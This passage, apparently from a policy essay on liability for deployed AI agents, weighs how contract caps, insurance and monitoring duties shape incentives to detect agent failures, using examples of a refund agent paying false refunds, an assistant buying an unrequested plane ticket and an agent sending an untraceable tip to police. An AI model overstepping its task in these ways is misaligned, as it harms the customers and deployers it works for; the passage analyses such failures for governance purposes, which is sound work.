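How strong that reason is depends on how liability grows with delay. If *p* is the chance of an incident in a given year, then

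yearly value of faster detection = *p* × (liability after slow detection − liability after fast detection)

Suppose an outside firm runs the shop's refund agent with no cumulative cap on refunds, and there is a 5% chance each year that the agent starts paying false refunds at full speed. The firm would lose $5,760,000 of the shop's money if it took a day to stop the agent, or $240,000 if it took an hour. If the firm had to repay everything, stopping the agent in an hour instead of a day would save it an average of $276,000 a year, which could pay for a good monitor and staff to respond to it.

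Now suppose the contract limits the firm's liability to $24,000. It would owe $24,000 whether it stopped the agent after an hour or a day, so faster detection would save it nothing. A fixed insurance payout has the same weakness. Hua and colleagues' scheme gives providers a reason to prevent violations and keep honest records, but the payout is the same whether the agent's breach lasted a minute or a week. A contract that rewards early detection would make the provider pay more for each hour before it stops the agent and tells the customer.

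Liability can also discourage a company from checking what its agents did, because whatever it finds may help someone sue it. This is most likely when outsiders can't trace the harm. Nobody at the Philadelphia police department could have linked the anonymous tip to Anthropic, so the threat of a lawsuit would have given Anthropic little reason to look for the tip. The argument for liability is therefore strongest where victims can identify the deployer and prove what its agent did. Elsewhere, a legal duty to monitor would probably do more than a larger penalty.

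### What users can fairly be asked to do

It is fair to give users duties they can carry out with the information they have. A person who asks an assistant to buy ingredients can set a budget, keep an administrator's password out of its reach and read a short list of purchases. If the list includes a plane ticket, the user can be expected to report it promptly.

Shavit and colleagues argue that the division of responsibility depends on the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital has the training to question its answer, so more responsibility may fall on the doctor. If a company sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should fall on the company. A deployer also has to tell users which tasks the agent can do reliably before blaming them for using it on others.

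An approval shouldn't shift responsibility to a user who had no real chance to judge the action. A finance clerk who sees a supplier's old and new bank accounts and has time to phone the supplier can fairly answer for approving the change. But if an employee clicks through 200 prompts a day that each show only a command, the deployer should answer for those approvals, because it designed the process and could have changed it.

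People who never chose to use the agent owe its deployer even less. The shop's customers can't see its logs and may not know that software handles their complaints. They can reply when a message is wrong. But if a customer has to write back to say that a refunded kettle caught fire, the shop should count that as a failure of its own detection, even if the customer wrote quickly.
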